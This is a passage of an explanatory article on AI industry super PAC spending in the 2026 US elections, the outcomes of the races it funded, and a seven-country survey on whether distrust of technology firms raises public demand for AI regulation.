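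After that the industry retreated. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future still had $34 million but spent mostly on safe seats. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout" and its fears about jobs.

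### Advertisements that left out AI

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a candidate in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, while its Republican arm praised one in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Public First also ran advertisements for and against Trump, depending on the audience. Many of both networks' advertisements did not mention AI.

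Groups that wanted tighter rules were more willing to raise the subject. Curi reports in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (2026) that Guardrails Alliance and the Democratic group Tomorrow Together ran advertisements attacking candidates over AI. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, linked AI to jobs and the cost of living and called it the most important issue of the election.

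AI's unpopularity probably explains why Leading the Future avoided mentioning it, but not why Public First did, since Public First had a popular position to advertise. Its strategists may have thought that voters cared more about other things. Cryptocurrency committees had also avoided their own subject in 2024, so avoiding the subject is partly just how single-industry committees campaign.

### How their candidates fared

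AI committees spent more on Graham than on any other candidate in a competitive general election, between $4.1 million and $4.8 million depending on the count. Leading the Future also backed losing Republicans in Montana and North Carolina. In Florida it supported the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who beat a Republican backed by Public First. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, lists one clear success for supporters of regulation, the Democrat Manny Rutinel in Colorado. Public First had spent $600,000 against his opponent.

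These results reflect party more than AI. Most Republicans in close races lost, whichever network had funded them. Overall success rates are no better as a guide, because committees can raise them by funding candidates who are bound to win. Fairshake, the largest cryptocurrency network, won all 74 of its races that had a clear or likely favourite but only 10 of its 18 competitive ones.

Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He may be right, but such spending is partly meant to make legislators afraid of the next campaign, and election results don't show whether it does. The money also gave opponents something to campaign against. One advertisement in South Carolina accused data centres of "bankrolling" Graham.

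### Does distrust make people want regulation?

In the best available test, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) did not find that people who distrust technology companies want more rules for them. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people through online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. They published the results in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* in July 2026.

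The researchers used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of proposals whose features vary at random. The proposed rules could aim to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, could be written by governments or technology firms, and could be national or international. Each person judged three pairs about AI at work, three about policing and three about war. Because the features are combined at random, researchers can work out how much each one adds to a proposal's appeal.

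Safety had the largest effect on people's choices. They chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large. The preference for safety was weakest in China, where it could have been due to chance.

The researchers also asked whether AI "requires regulation", and most people in every country agreed. Agreement was stronger among people who saw AI as a serious risk, knew more about it, or were older, richer or better educated. Trust in technology firms, trust in government, political ideology and occupation did not significantly predict agreement.

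In Lundgren and Tallberg's analysis, people who trust the companies seem to want rules about as much as people who don't, which is a serious problem for the idea that the industry's bad reputation creates the demand for rules. But the analysis compared people with similar views of AI's risks. If distrusting Meta or OpenAI makes someone think AI is riskier, which seems likely, then part of distrust's effect would show up as an effect of perceived risk. The survey also took place at one moment, so it cannot show what happens when trust falls. The results fit best with distrust increasing the demand for rules indirectly, by making people more afraid of what companies will do with AI.

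People preferred governments to technology firms for writing the rules on policing and war, but had no clear preference about who should write them for AI in the workplace, which is awkward for supporters of tighter employment rules. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may also doubt that the government would protect it, as many Americans doubted in 2019 that the government should decide what people could post on Facebook.

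### Continued growth

People kept using AI during the backlash, and more American adults used chatbots than two years before. A Gallup survey that Alberto cites found that young people used AI as much as in the previous year, although far more of them were angry about it. Investors remained interested. Anthropic was considering selling shares to the public in October 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St., and developers kept planning new data centres despite local opposition.

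Dislike of AI does not reduce demand for it much, because the people who dislike it often don't decide whether to buy it. A call centre's owner, for example, buys the software, and callers may not know that software answered them. A dismissed agent who gives up ChatGPT doesn't save anyone's job. Politics can change the owner's choice only through laws that make the software more expensive or layoffs harder. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and Trump can veto its bills until his term ends in January 2029.
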